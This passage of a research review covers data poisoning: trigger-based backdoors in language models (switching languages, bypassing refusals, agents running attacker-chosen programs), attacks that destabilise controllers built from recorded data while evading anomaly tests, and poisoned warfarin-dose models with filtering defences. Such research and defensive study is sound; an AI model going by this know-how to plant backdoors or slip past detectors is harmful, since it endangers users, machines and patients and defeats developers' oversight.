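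Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. This time the trigger was three Latin-looking words, meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

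Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. The linear formula above does not account for this. Many training methods limit the size of each step, so doubling the poison in one batch does not double its effect.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

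The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the trigger. Even when they raised the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack's success rate.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service and tested the switch to German with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

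The researchers fitted a formula to these results. In it, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By that formula, an attack on a dataset 100 times as large needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well, so extending this one far beyond the tested range would be unwise.

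The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the training steps were 16 times as large. Poisoned examples worked best when mixed evenly through the data. When they all came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

### Where the share still matters

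For damage to a model's general quality, the share is still the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on randomly corrupted text with matching clean models. Perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the poisoned share ε:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

Simple theory gives an exponent of a = 2. A small share ε of poisoned data shifts the best parameters in proportion to ε, and because the error on clean data is flat at its minimum, that shift raises the error only in proportion to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples with unusually large effects, but they treat this explanation as a hypothesis for real language models. They did not test backdoors.

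Their result is compatible with the 250-document finding. When corrupted text affects ordinary predictions, clean text on the same subject counteracts it, so the effect depends on the corrupted text's share of the data. That share matters much less for a backdoor with a made-up trigger, because almost no clean text contains the trigger.

### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s, although the training data had included no patched images of those digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same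 number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone are ambiguous. Every digit from 0 to 4 in the first training set has both the patch and the label 7, so the model can learn to predict 7 from the digit's shape as easily as from the patch. When clean images of the same digits are added, only the patch predicts the label 7.

The effect was stronger in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of the model to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned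 Michael, and never otherwise.

They describe the effect with a small regression model. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise it above 14%.

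In this model, the number of poisoned examples limits how effective the attack can be, and the clean data determine how close it comes to that limit. The experiments support the first point, since even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the habit. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset fully describes a poisoning budget, because the rest of the data affects what those examples teach. A developer who checks a new batch of data by training a model on that batch alone may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

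Souly and colleagues had included this kind of contrast in their fine-tuning data by pairing every harmful request that contained the trigger with a counterpart that lacked it, which the model was trained to refuse. Ordinary web text might provide a similar contrast in pretraining, but Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

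After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and this post-training could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not assess realistic post-training, but they ran a simplified version on models with the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

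This test favoured the defender because the extra examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, a switch to German. A developer who did not know about that behaviour would have no reason to collect such examples. By contrast, developers train models to refuse harmful requests even when they don't suspect poisoning.

Two experiments from 2026 gave opposite results on whether larger models are more at risk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

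In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

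In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of test requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so the rate per attempt was lower. Right after pretraining, the success rate was low because the models had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. The first stage of post-training taught them that format, and the backdoor then worked on 92.0% of requests for the largest model. The two later stages barely changed that figure. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

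The results may differ because the teams planted different kinds of behaviour. The preference that Graf and colleagues planted had no trigger, so clean fine-tuning could weaken it along with the model's other behaviours. Clean post-training data are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger followed by the correct response, so they provide little training signal to remove the backdoor. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

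### Harder behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and results from Hu and colleagues suggest that 250 documents would not be enough to produce a more useful one. With the rare string as trigger, they reduced the poison in the largest model's data to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish. The attack then succeeded on 1.4% of requests, again counting the best of 32 attempts, compared with 20.0% when the poison made up 0.1% of the data. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run. Every dataset had 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, and the experiment cannot show which of them matters for this behaviour.

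Anthropic likewise leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, and Anthropic regards this as the main obstacle. Developers filter web text heavily. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment posted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a typical training set, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments. The attacker may need even more, because these comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody in these studies tested whether 250 short comments would work as well. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues'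 tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

If a share p of the inputs a model receives in use contain the trigger, its overall error is:

error in use = (1 − p) × error on ordinary inputs + p × error on triggered inputs

A clean test set measures only the error on ordinary inputs. Even a test set drawn from real use would probably miss a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including none of those inputs. Failing on all of them would also change the average error by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

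In two experiments, poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

A poisoned model can even score higher on benchmarks than a clean one. Llama answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 50 after fine-tuning on clean data. A version fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 answered 75 correctly. Souly and colleagues suggest this was because its training data were more varied. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions by this score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

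Guessing the trigger is not practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10¹⁴ three-word phrases, and the models mostly behaved normally when Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the real trigger. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers are a partial exception. These paths already occur on the target company's computers, so the attacker does not need to insert a trigger, but a tester working with such paths could set off the backdoor by accident.

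## Simulations of physical systems controlled from recorded data

The poisoned models described so far give wrong labels or produce unwanted text. Poisoned records can also lead an engineer to build a controller that makes a machine unstable. A controller reads measurements from a machine and sets its inputs. For example, a heating controller reads the room temperature and adjusts the airflow. Engineers traditionally design controllers from a mathematical model of the machine. In data-driven control, they run an experiment, record the inputs and measurements, and compute the controller directly from those records.

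### How records become a controller

Let x be the state of the machine, such as its temperature relative to a target, and let u be the input that the controller sets. In a simple linear system, the state one time step later is:

x' = ax + bu

The designer doesn't know a and b, but has records of x, u and x' from the experiment. The designer usually wants a rule u = Kx, where K is a fixed number. The machine then follows x' = (a + bK)x, and disturbances die out if a + bK lies between −1 and 1. With several measured quantities, a, b and K become matrices, and the eigenvalues of a + bK must all be smaller than 1 in size.

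An attacker could alter the records at the sensors, in the communication links or in storage. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older practice of first fitting a model gave engineers a natural opportunity to look for inconsistencies. Direct methods skip that step, but *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) notes that the controller depends critically on the collected data with either approach. A model fitted to poisoned records is not an independent check on them, so such a check has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the physics of the machine.

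Control errors also build up, unlike a classifier's errors on separate images, because a bad control input changes the state from which the next step starts. If a faulty controller lets disturbances grow by 10% per step, a disturbance is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

### A shift that defeats every stabilising controller

Digge and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite the recorded states so that any controller that stabilises the system described by the altered records will destabilise the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know a, b or the design method, but must be able to read the whole record and rewrite all the states in it. The proof covers linear systems in which sensors measure every part of the state.

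A one-variable example shows how the attack works. Suppose the true system is x' = 1.2x + u, so that without control a disturbance grows by 20% per step. The attacker adds 2x to each recorded next state. A record with x = 1 and u = 0 now shows a next state of 3.2 instead of 1.2, and a record with x = 2 and u = −1 shows 5.4 instead of 1.4. Both fit a different system perfectly:

apparent system: x' = 3.2x + u

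The designer picks u = −3.2x, which would bring the apparent system to zero in one step. The real system instead follows:

x' = 1.2x − 3.2x = −2x

Starting from 1, the state goes to −2, 4, −8 and so on, and its size passes 1,000 after ten steps.

A gentler controller would not have helped. With u = −kx, the apparent system is stable only if 3.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 2.2 and 4.2. For those values, the real factor, 1.2 − k, lies between −3 and −1, so the real system diverges.

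The attacker adds δx to each recorded next state, so each real factor equals the apparent factor minus δ. Stable factors lie between −1 and 1, so a shift of 2 or more moves all of them out of the stable region. With several measured quantities, the attack shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount.

Digge and colleagues proved that for any shift δ smaller than 2, some controller stabilises both the real and the apparent system. With δ = 1, for example, the apparent system is x' = 2.2x + u, and any k between 1.2 and 2.2 works for both. But a smaller shift may be enough if the attacker knows how the designer chooses a controller. If the designer always picks the one that should bring the state to zero in one step, the real system's state is multiplied by −δ at each step, so any shift above 1 makes it diverge.

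Adding δx to each next state is enough if the file contains separate one-step experiments. In one continuous recording, each reading appears twice, as the next state in one record and the current state in the following one, so this change would make the two copies differ. Digge and colleagues therefore give a second procedure, which rewrites the recording one step at a time. At each step, it combines genuine records to calculate how the real system would respond to the changes made so far, and then adds the shift. In the one-variable example with no input, the true series 1, 1.2, 1.44 becomes 1, 3.2, 10.24, the series the apparent system would have produced.

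They tested both versions in a simulation of a chemical reactor with four measured quantities and two inputs, using 15 time steps of data and δ = −2. Each time, the design program found a valid controller for the apparent system, but the real system diverged under it. All the real system's eigenvalues were also outside the stable range when the simulation included random noise of up to ±0.05.

The program's success is weak evidence that the attack is stealthy, though Digge and colleagues take it as a sign of stealth. In their simulation, the falsified recording grew exponentially, which anyone who plotted it might notice. In the one-variable example, a state of 1 with no input reaches about 15 after 15 steps in the real system and about 38 million in the falsified recording.

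A negative shift can avoid this growth. With δ = −2, the apparent factor is −0.8 instead of 1.2, so the falsified series shrinks while the real one grows. The falsified series also changes sign at every step, whereas a real room doesn't go from too warm to too cold and back every few minutes. Frequent readings make such shifts easier to spot, because the state barely changes between readings and the true factor is close to 1, but the attacker has to make it look like at least 3 or at most −1. Rough physical knowledge might therefore be enough to expose this attack. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who shifted only the eigenvalues closest to instability could succeed with much smaller changes, but they leave that for future work.

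### Random error in the same records

Random error in the recorded next states does much less harm. Suppose the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the current states vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Least squares, the usual method, estimates a and b by minimising the squared differences between the recorded and predicted next states. With N separate one-step experiments, the estimate of a has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for 100 records and 0.005 for 10,000.

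If the estimate were 1.25 instead of 1.2, the designer would pick u = −1.25x, and the real system would follow x' = −0.05x and settle almost at once. With this kind of controller, the system would diverge only if the estimate were wrong by more than 1, which is 20 standard deviations even with only 100 records. The attacker's changes have a much larger effect because each is proportional to the current state, so they all push the estimate in the same direction.

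Random error in the recorded *current* states is more of a problem, because it causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If this error also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of a approaches:

1.2 × (variance of x) / (variance of x + variance of the error) = 1.2 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.96

An unstable system now looks stable. The control u = −0.96x would still stabilize the real system, giving x' = 0.24x, but a designer who concludes that no control is needed leaves the state to grow by 20% per step. Random error can therefore cause a serious failure too, depending on which column of the record it affects and how the designer uses the estimate.

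*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives an extreme case. The true system is x' = 0.7x + 0.5u plus noise, and an attacker replaces the recorded inputs u with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. As the recording gets longer, the estimated effect of the input approaches zero instead of 0.5, so the designer would conclude that the input does nothing. A software fault that shuffled the input column would have the same result.

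### Crafted changes and white noise

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) compared crafted changes to recorded data with random ones on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control engineering. They attacked virtual reference feedback tuning, in which the designer specifies how the finished system should respond to a target. For each recorded output, the method calculates which target would have produced it if the system already responded that way. The gap between that target and the output is the error the controller would have had to correct. The method then uses least squares to find the controller that best turns these errors into the recorded inputs.

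The attacker sees the data and knows the design method, but has no model of the machine. They may alter every reading, but the total size of the changes is limited relative to the original signal. As in the attacks on classifiers, the attacker solves one optimisation problem nested inside another, here to maximise the controller's design error on the clean data.

White noise that changed the inputs by at most 20% did not significantly affect performance, but crafted changes did much more damage. The least-squares argument helps explain the difference. The method tries to predict the recorded inputs, so zero-mean errors in them tend to average out. Noise in the outputs would have been a harder test, because the method calculates its predictions from the outputs.

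The table shows how often the crafted changes made the controlled system unstable in 512 simulations per setting. The designer applied a short pulse to the machine in one kind of experiment and a continuously varying random input in the other.

| Experiment | Limit on input changes | Outputs changed by up to 1% | Up to 3.7% | Up to 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | None allowed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
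| Pulse | 10% | 0.8% | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Pulse | 20% | 47.1% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Random input | None allowed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random input | 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Random input | 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Some of these numbers fall as the attacker's budget rises. Worst-case damage can't fall this way, because an attacker with a larger budget can always repeat a weaker attack. The attack maximised the design error, and a large design error doesn't always mean instability. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might have done better in the pulse experiments.

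The random input is the better experiment for the designer because it reveals more of the machine's behaviour. Russo and Proutiere also proved a bound on how far an attack of a given size can move the controller's settings, and the bound is tighter when the data are more informative. Yet the experiments with random inputs had the highest rates of instability. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data can help an attacker.

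Changing only the outputs almost never caused instability, and Russo and Proutiere suggest that designers strictly check the integrity of the input data. That advice may not carry over to other design methods. The attack by Digge and colleagues alters only the states, partly because the designer chose the inputs and could notice changes to them more easily. Russo and Proutiere also attacked a different design method on a model of the same chemical reactor. In preliminary tests, tiny changes to the measurements made the reactor unstable.

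More data made the simulated reactor easier to attack, although it is the usual remedy for random error. When the attacker altered the inputs, the attack succeeded with smaller changes to each reading when there were 50 readings than when there were 15. The limit on changes applied to each reading separately, so a longer recording gave the attacker more numbers to change.

### A heated apartment and walking robots

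Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, applied the same design method and attack to a more realistic system, a detailed nonlinear simulation of an apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. The controller adjusts the airflow to keep the living room at 21°C. They report that subtle changes to the data can significantly worsen the controller's performance, but acknowledge that such an attack may leave the system stable or only slightly affected.

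They also ran tests without an attacker. To collect data, they set the airflow at random in an empty apartment and took a reading every nine minutes. In one version, they let the random settings vary so widely that many hit the limits of the ventilation system, as might happen if a designer forgot about those limits. With 100 readings, eight of the 50 resulting controllers failed their quality criterion, and six of those had a typical temperature error of about 5°C. With 1,000 readings, all 50 controllers were good. A careless experiment can therefore also produce a badly faulty controller, but here more data solved the problem.

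Robots can learn from recordings in a different way, by imitating demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, each training example consists of a state and the action that the demonstrator took in it, so the action serves as the label. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, corrupted between 20% and 100% of the demonstrations for four simulated walking robots. They did this in four ways, all of which they call poisoning:

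- They added random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical range.
- They added random noise to the states, with a standard deviation of 5% of each measurement's normal variation.
- They shuffled the recorded next states in the later part of a demonstration.
- They reversed the sign of every positive reward, so that good behaviour appeared bad.

Of the four corruptions, only the reversed rewards simulate an adversary, and the other three are random. None of them involves an attacker who picks the demonstrations that would do the most damage.

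Action noise did the most harm. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with noise in every demonstration, ordinary cloning scored about 2,500, while Pandian and Baheri's new method scored more than 10,000. Reversed rewards had less effect on cloning, which learns from states and actions. They did much more damage to BRAC, which does learn from rewards and scored below −1,000 on two of the four robots.

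Random corruption harmed cloning more than adversarial corruption did. This seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that worst-case tampering matters more, because the action noise was very large and the adversary attacked a signal that ordinary cloning ignores. A fairer test would compare random noise with actions that an attacker had made consistently wrong in particular situations.

The new method needs a small set of demonstrations verified as clean. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from the main dataset, then gives more weight to demonstrations in the main dataset that resemble the verified ones. It kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of the demonstrations corrupted. Pandian and Baheri prove an error bound that doesn't depend on the share of corrupted demonstrations, but with the settings they used, it holds only up to a share of one half. The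 method's strong results at 100% corruption are hard to explain, because the main dataset then contains no clean demonstrations to favour and the method uses the verified ones only to set the weights.

Neither study tested a poisoned controller on physical equipment, and the experiments on the transmission and the reactor were also simulations. A real machine may have safety limits that stop it before a growing error does damage, or parts that fail sooner than a simulation would predict. Tsuboi and colleagues cite autonomous driving as an area where researchers have shown that such attacks matter in practice.

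### Looking for tampering in a recording

A designer can look for tampering in the residuals, the differences between the recorded next states and those the fitted model predicts. Russo adapted several standard statistical tests for this purpose. One checks whether the inputs help predict the next state at all. In his example with replaced inputs, the test statistic was about 0.15 for 1,000 readings, compared with 233 for the clean recording. Another checks whether the residuals are larger than the system's known noise would explain. Independent random changes to the readings make the residuals larger, so this test can catch careless tampering as well as faulty sensors.

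A further test checks for correlation between successive residuals. An altered reading affects two of them, since it is the next state in one record and the current state in the following one. When Russo simulated an attack that made the residuals as large as possible, the test of residual size detected it easily even when the changes to the readings were small.

An attacker who plans for these tests can often pass them. The one-variable attack on separate one-step records leaves the residuals unchanged. If the true system is x' = 1.2x + u plus noise, adding 2x to each next state gives x' = 3.2x + u plus the same noise. A designer would have reason to question the data only if they knew that 3.2 was implausible.

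Russo also designed an attack that maximises the error in the estimated system while keeping every test statistic within a set margin of its clean value. For a simulated system with four measured quantities and 500 time steps, the attack adjusted 2,504 numbers. With a margin of 5%, the average error in the estimated matrix a was about 2, as large as the shift Digge and colleagues need. Russo could not detect the tampering from the statistics he checked. He suggests encrypting the data or adding a hidden watermark to them.

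Tsuboi and colleagues found ways to alter sensor readings without changing the anomaly score. Their score is the smallest sum of squared residuals, scaled by the expected noise, across all the models that the designer thinks possible. They assume the attacker knows the true system and the design method, and can intercept each sensor reading as it arrives. The attacker applies the same transformation to every reading, so it doesn't need to see the whole recording in advance.

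With one variable, the only change of this kind is to reverse the sign of every reading. The true system x' = 1.2x + u then appears as:

x' = 1.2x − u

The residuals change sign too, but their squares stay the same, and so does the score. The designer picks u = 1.2x to bring the apparent system to zero. The attack ends before the designer installs the controller, so the controller receives genuine readings and the real system follows x' = 2.4x. With several variables, the attacker can also mix the readings, for instance by rotating them, as long as the noise keeps the same statistical pattern.

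On a standard test system, the best transformation produced a controller under which the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 2.674, while the anomaly score stayed almost exactly zero. An existing attack that changed the data by a similar amount produced a magnitude of only 1.234 and raised the score to about 22,000. Previous studies had often measured stealth by the size of the changes, which is a poor indicator of whether a detector would notice them.

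However, the theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about b, the effect of the input. Someone who knows that opening a heating valve warms a room would reject a model in which opening the valve cools it. An attack that a particular statistical test cannot detect can therefore still be obvious to an engineer.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no detector that uses only the dataset can determine with certainty whether an attack has taken place. Suppose a file contains temperatures and pressures, and an attacker may have altered the pressures. In one case, the gauge measures pressure correctly and nobody has changed the file. In another, the gauge's output is the pressure plus the temperature, and an attacker has subtracted the temperature from the recorded values. The two files are identical, so any detector must give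 the same result for both. A designer who knew how the gauge works could rule out the second case, but in the paper's setting the designer has only the data.

The problem remains even if the designer knows that the attacker can alter only one sensor's records. Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected records add nothing to a design that must work in the worst case. For example, a designer whose only pressure records are unprotected can't guarantee that the pressure will stay within a safe limit. Russo's tests can still be useful, because they use additional knowledge, such as the size of the noise, and aim to make undetected tampering unlikely rather than impossible.

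As a remedy, Shinohara and colleagues propose keeping some of the records in protected storage. Their controller starts with only the protected records. While it runs, it collects new measurements, and once these are varied enough, it uses them to reconstruct the original values of the unprotected records. It can then use the full set of sensors again, and under certain conditions performs as well as a controller designed from an exact model of the system. They demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

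This works only if the protected records contain enough information to determine the system's whole state and the new measurements are genuine. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also tamper with the live sensors.

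## Experiments on clinical data and medical models

Doctors rarely have a firm way to check a medical dataset for poisoning, because patients with similar records often need different treatment. An engineer, by contrast, can check a suspect recording against the physics of the machine. Researchers have poisoned models that predict drug doses, answer medical questions and classify scans. These experiments all used stored data and did not involve treating patients.

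### What exposes clinical data

The training data for one medical AI system can come from hundreds of collection points, including hospitals, clinics, imaging centres, laboratories and home monitoring devices (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*). Radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators add records as part of their jobs, so any of them could insert a false one without breaking into a computer.

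The labels often come from routine records, which staff write to treat patients or bill for treatment. Errors in these records can pass from one model to the next. If a model wrongly clears a patient and nobody orders another test, the patient's file will list them as healthy, and the next model may learn from that file. Abtahi and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI scribes, which write up consultations and may later be trained on their own notes.

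Many clinical datasets are also small. Specialised imaging datasets, for example, often contain only 10,000 to 50,000 images. Rare conditions have only a few genuine records, so an attacker needs few poisoned records to outnumber them, as with the 30 rare patients in the opening example.

Privacy rules make tampering harder to investigate. To find a coordinated set of false records, an analyst has to compare many patients' files, often across hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues argue that American and European privacy law discourages such comparisons. They acknowledge that both bodies of law allow data processing for legitimate security purposes, so the obstacles are mostly practical, such as setting up formal monitoring and documenting the reasons for it.

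An error may show up in patient outcomes late or never. Suppose a poisoned model raises the transplant failure rate in one group of patients from 10% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,800 patients in each of the groups it compares. Surgeons perform only about 40,000 transplants a year in the United States, and small groups of patients account for few of them.

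A fault can go uncorrected for years even when no attacker caused it. Abtahi and colleagues cite a formula for kidney function that adjusted for race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until it was removed in 2022. Slow detection is therefore a reason to worry about any systematic error, whether or not it was deliberate.

### Warfarin doses with a fifth of the data poisoned

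Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can let clots form. The right dose varies between patients, so researchers have trained models to predict it from demographics, genetic variants and other medication.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked models of this kind. They took 1,400 records from a public warfarin dataset and trained on a third of them, about 467. The models were linear, so each predicted dose was a weighted sum of the patient's details. The two main versions, ridge regression and LASSO, penalise large weights in different ways.

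The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and could add records but not edit existing ones. The attack copied the records of randomly chosen patients and moved the doses in the copies to the opposite end of the permitted range. It then adjusted the copies' doses and patient details step by step to increase the model's error, using the nested optimisation described earlier.

The main results are for a poisoning rate of 20%, the highest that Jagielski and colleagues tested. They define the rate as a share of the enlarged training set, so 20% means about 117 false records alongside the 467 genuine ones. The table shows how much the predicted doses changed.

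| Share of patients | Change with LASSO | Change with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | At least 93% | At least 88% |
| Half | At least 139% | At least 151% |
| One-tenth | At least 359% | At least 460% |

For LASSO, the median change was 139%, and a tenth of the patients had changes of 359% or more. Jagielski and colleagues describe these figures as average changes for half and a tenth of the patients, but their table lists them as quantiles. At a poisoning rate of 8%, or about 41 false records, the median change was still 75%.

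These are very large changes. The clean model's median prediction was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. Only a tenth of the clean model's predictions were above 52.5 mg.

The attacker did not need the actual training file. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the poison using a different set of similar records, the attacked model's squared error was 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge regression than with the original attack. If the original attack were optimal, an attack with less information should not have done better, so even these results may understate the worst case.

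### One contributor's share of the data

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added poisoned records equal to 2% of the warfarin dataset. They chose this budget because the dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. It is more realistic than a fifth of the training data, which is a lot for one person to supply.

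The attacker controls only the records they contribute, doesn't know which type of model the victim will train, and has a separate, smaller set of similar data. This setup largely answers the objection that attackers can rarely choose freely among other people's records.

The attack is simple enough to carry out without training a model:

1. For each record in the attacker's own data, calculate how far the dose could move within the permitted range.
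2. Select the records whose doses could move the furthest.
3. Keep the patients' details, but set each dose to the far end of the range.

Müller and colleagues trained seven types of model and measured the average error in the predicted dose. They also counted how many predictions were acceptable, meaning within 20% of the dose the patient needed. The table includes results for iTrim, a filter they developed to remove suspicious records before training.

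| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poison | Error, 2% poison and iTrim | Fall in acceptable doses without iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | None (1% rise) |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 21% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 11% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 22% |
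| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 14% |

Across the seven models, error rose by a median of 29% and the number of acceptable doses fell by a median of 21% relative to the clean model. This means that for every 100 patients who received an acceptable prediction from the clean model, about 79 did from the poisoned one.

Huber regression, which limits the influence of records that fit badly, was an exception that the medians don't show. It hardly changed. A hospital using it would have been almost unaffected by this attack, even without knowing that one had taken place.

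### What random dosing errors would do

Neither study measured the effect of random errors at the same budget, so neither shows directly how much the attacker gained by choosing the false doses. A simplified calculation gives some idea. Suppose a model predicts the average dose for every patient, as least squares does when it has no patient details to use. The training data contain 1,000 genuine records with an average dose of 30 mg a week, and the highest permitted dose is 300 mg.

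An attacker who adds 20 records with a dose of 300 mg raises the average to:

(1,000 × 30 + 20 × 300) / 1,020 = 35.3 mg

Now suppose the 20 extra records come from real patients, but a clerk mistyped the doses, with random errors of about 10 mg in either direction. The errors mostly cancel, so they typically move the average by only about 0.04 mg. The attack moves it by 5.3 mg, more than 100 times as far.

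Random errors don't always cancel, though. Doses can't fall below zero but can be far too high, so large accidental errors tend to raise the average. If a software fault gave the 20 records random doses spread evenly between 0 and 300 mg, their average would be about 150 mg and the overall average would rise to 32.4 mg. The attacker raises the overall average by a little over twice as much as this fault does, but by vastly more than small typing errors do.

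### Filters that discard badly fitting records

Jagielski and colleagues also developed a defence called TRIM, on which iTrim builds. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of the data, then refits it to the records in the full dataset that fit best, and repeats the refitting until the selection stops changing. In most of their experiments, TRIM kept the squared error within 1% of the clean model's.

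They also proved a bound for the best possible selection, though TRIM may not find it. If there are α poisoned records for every clean one, then for at least a share 1 − α of the clean records:

average squared error ≤ (training loss of the clean model) / (1 − α)

With 117 poisoned and 467 clean records, α is about 0.25. Under the bound, the error on about 350 of the 467 clean records can be at most a third larger than the clean model's loss.

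The guarantee does not cover the other 117. A filter like TRIM discards records that fit badly, and these may well include patients with an unusual condition. In the opening example, all 30 rare patients could fall outside the guarantee.

TRIM also requires the number of records to discard, and Jagielski and colleagues supplied the true number. Müller and colleagues point out that a real defender would not know it. Their iTrim runs TRIM with a series of guesses, starting from zero, and stops when discarding more records barely improves the fit. In the warfarin experiment, iTrim undid nearly all the damage.

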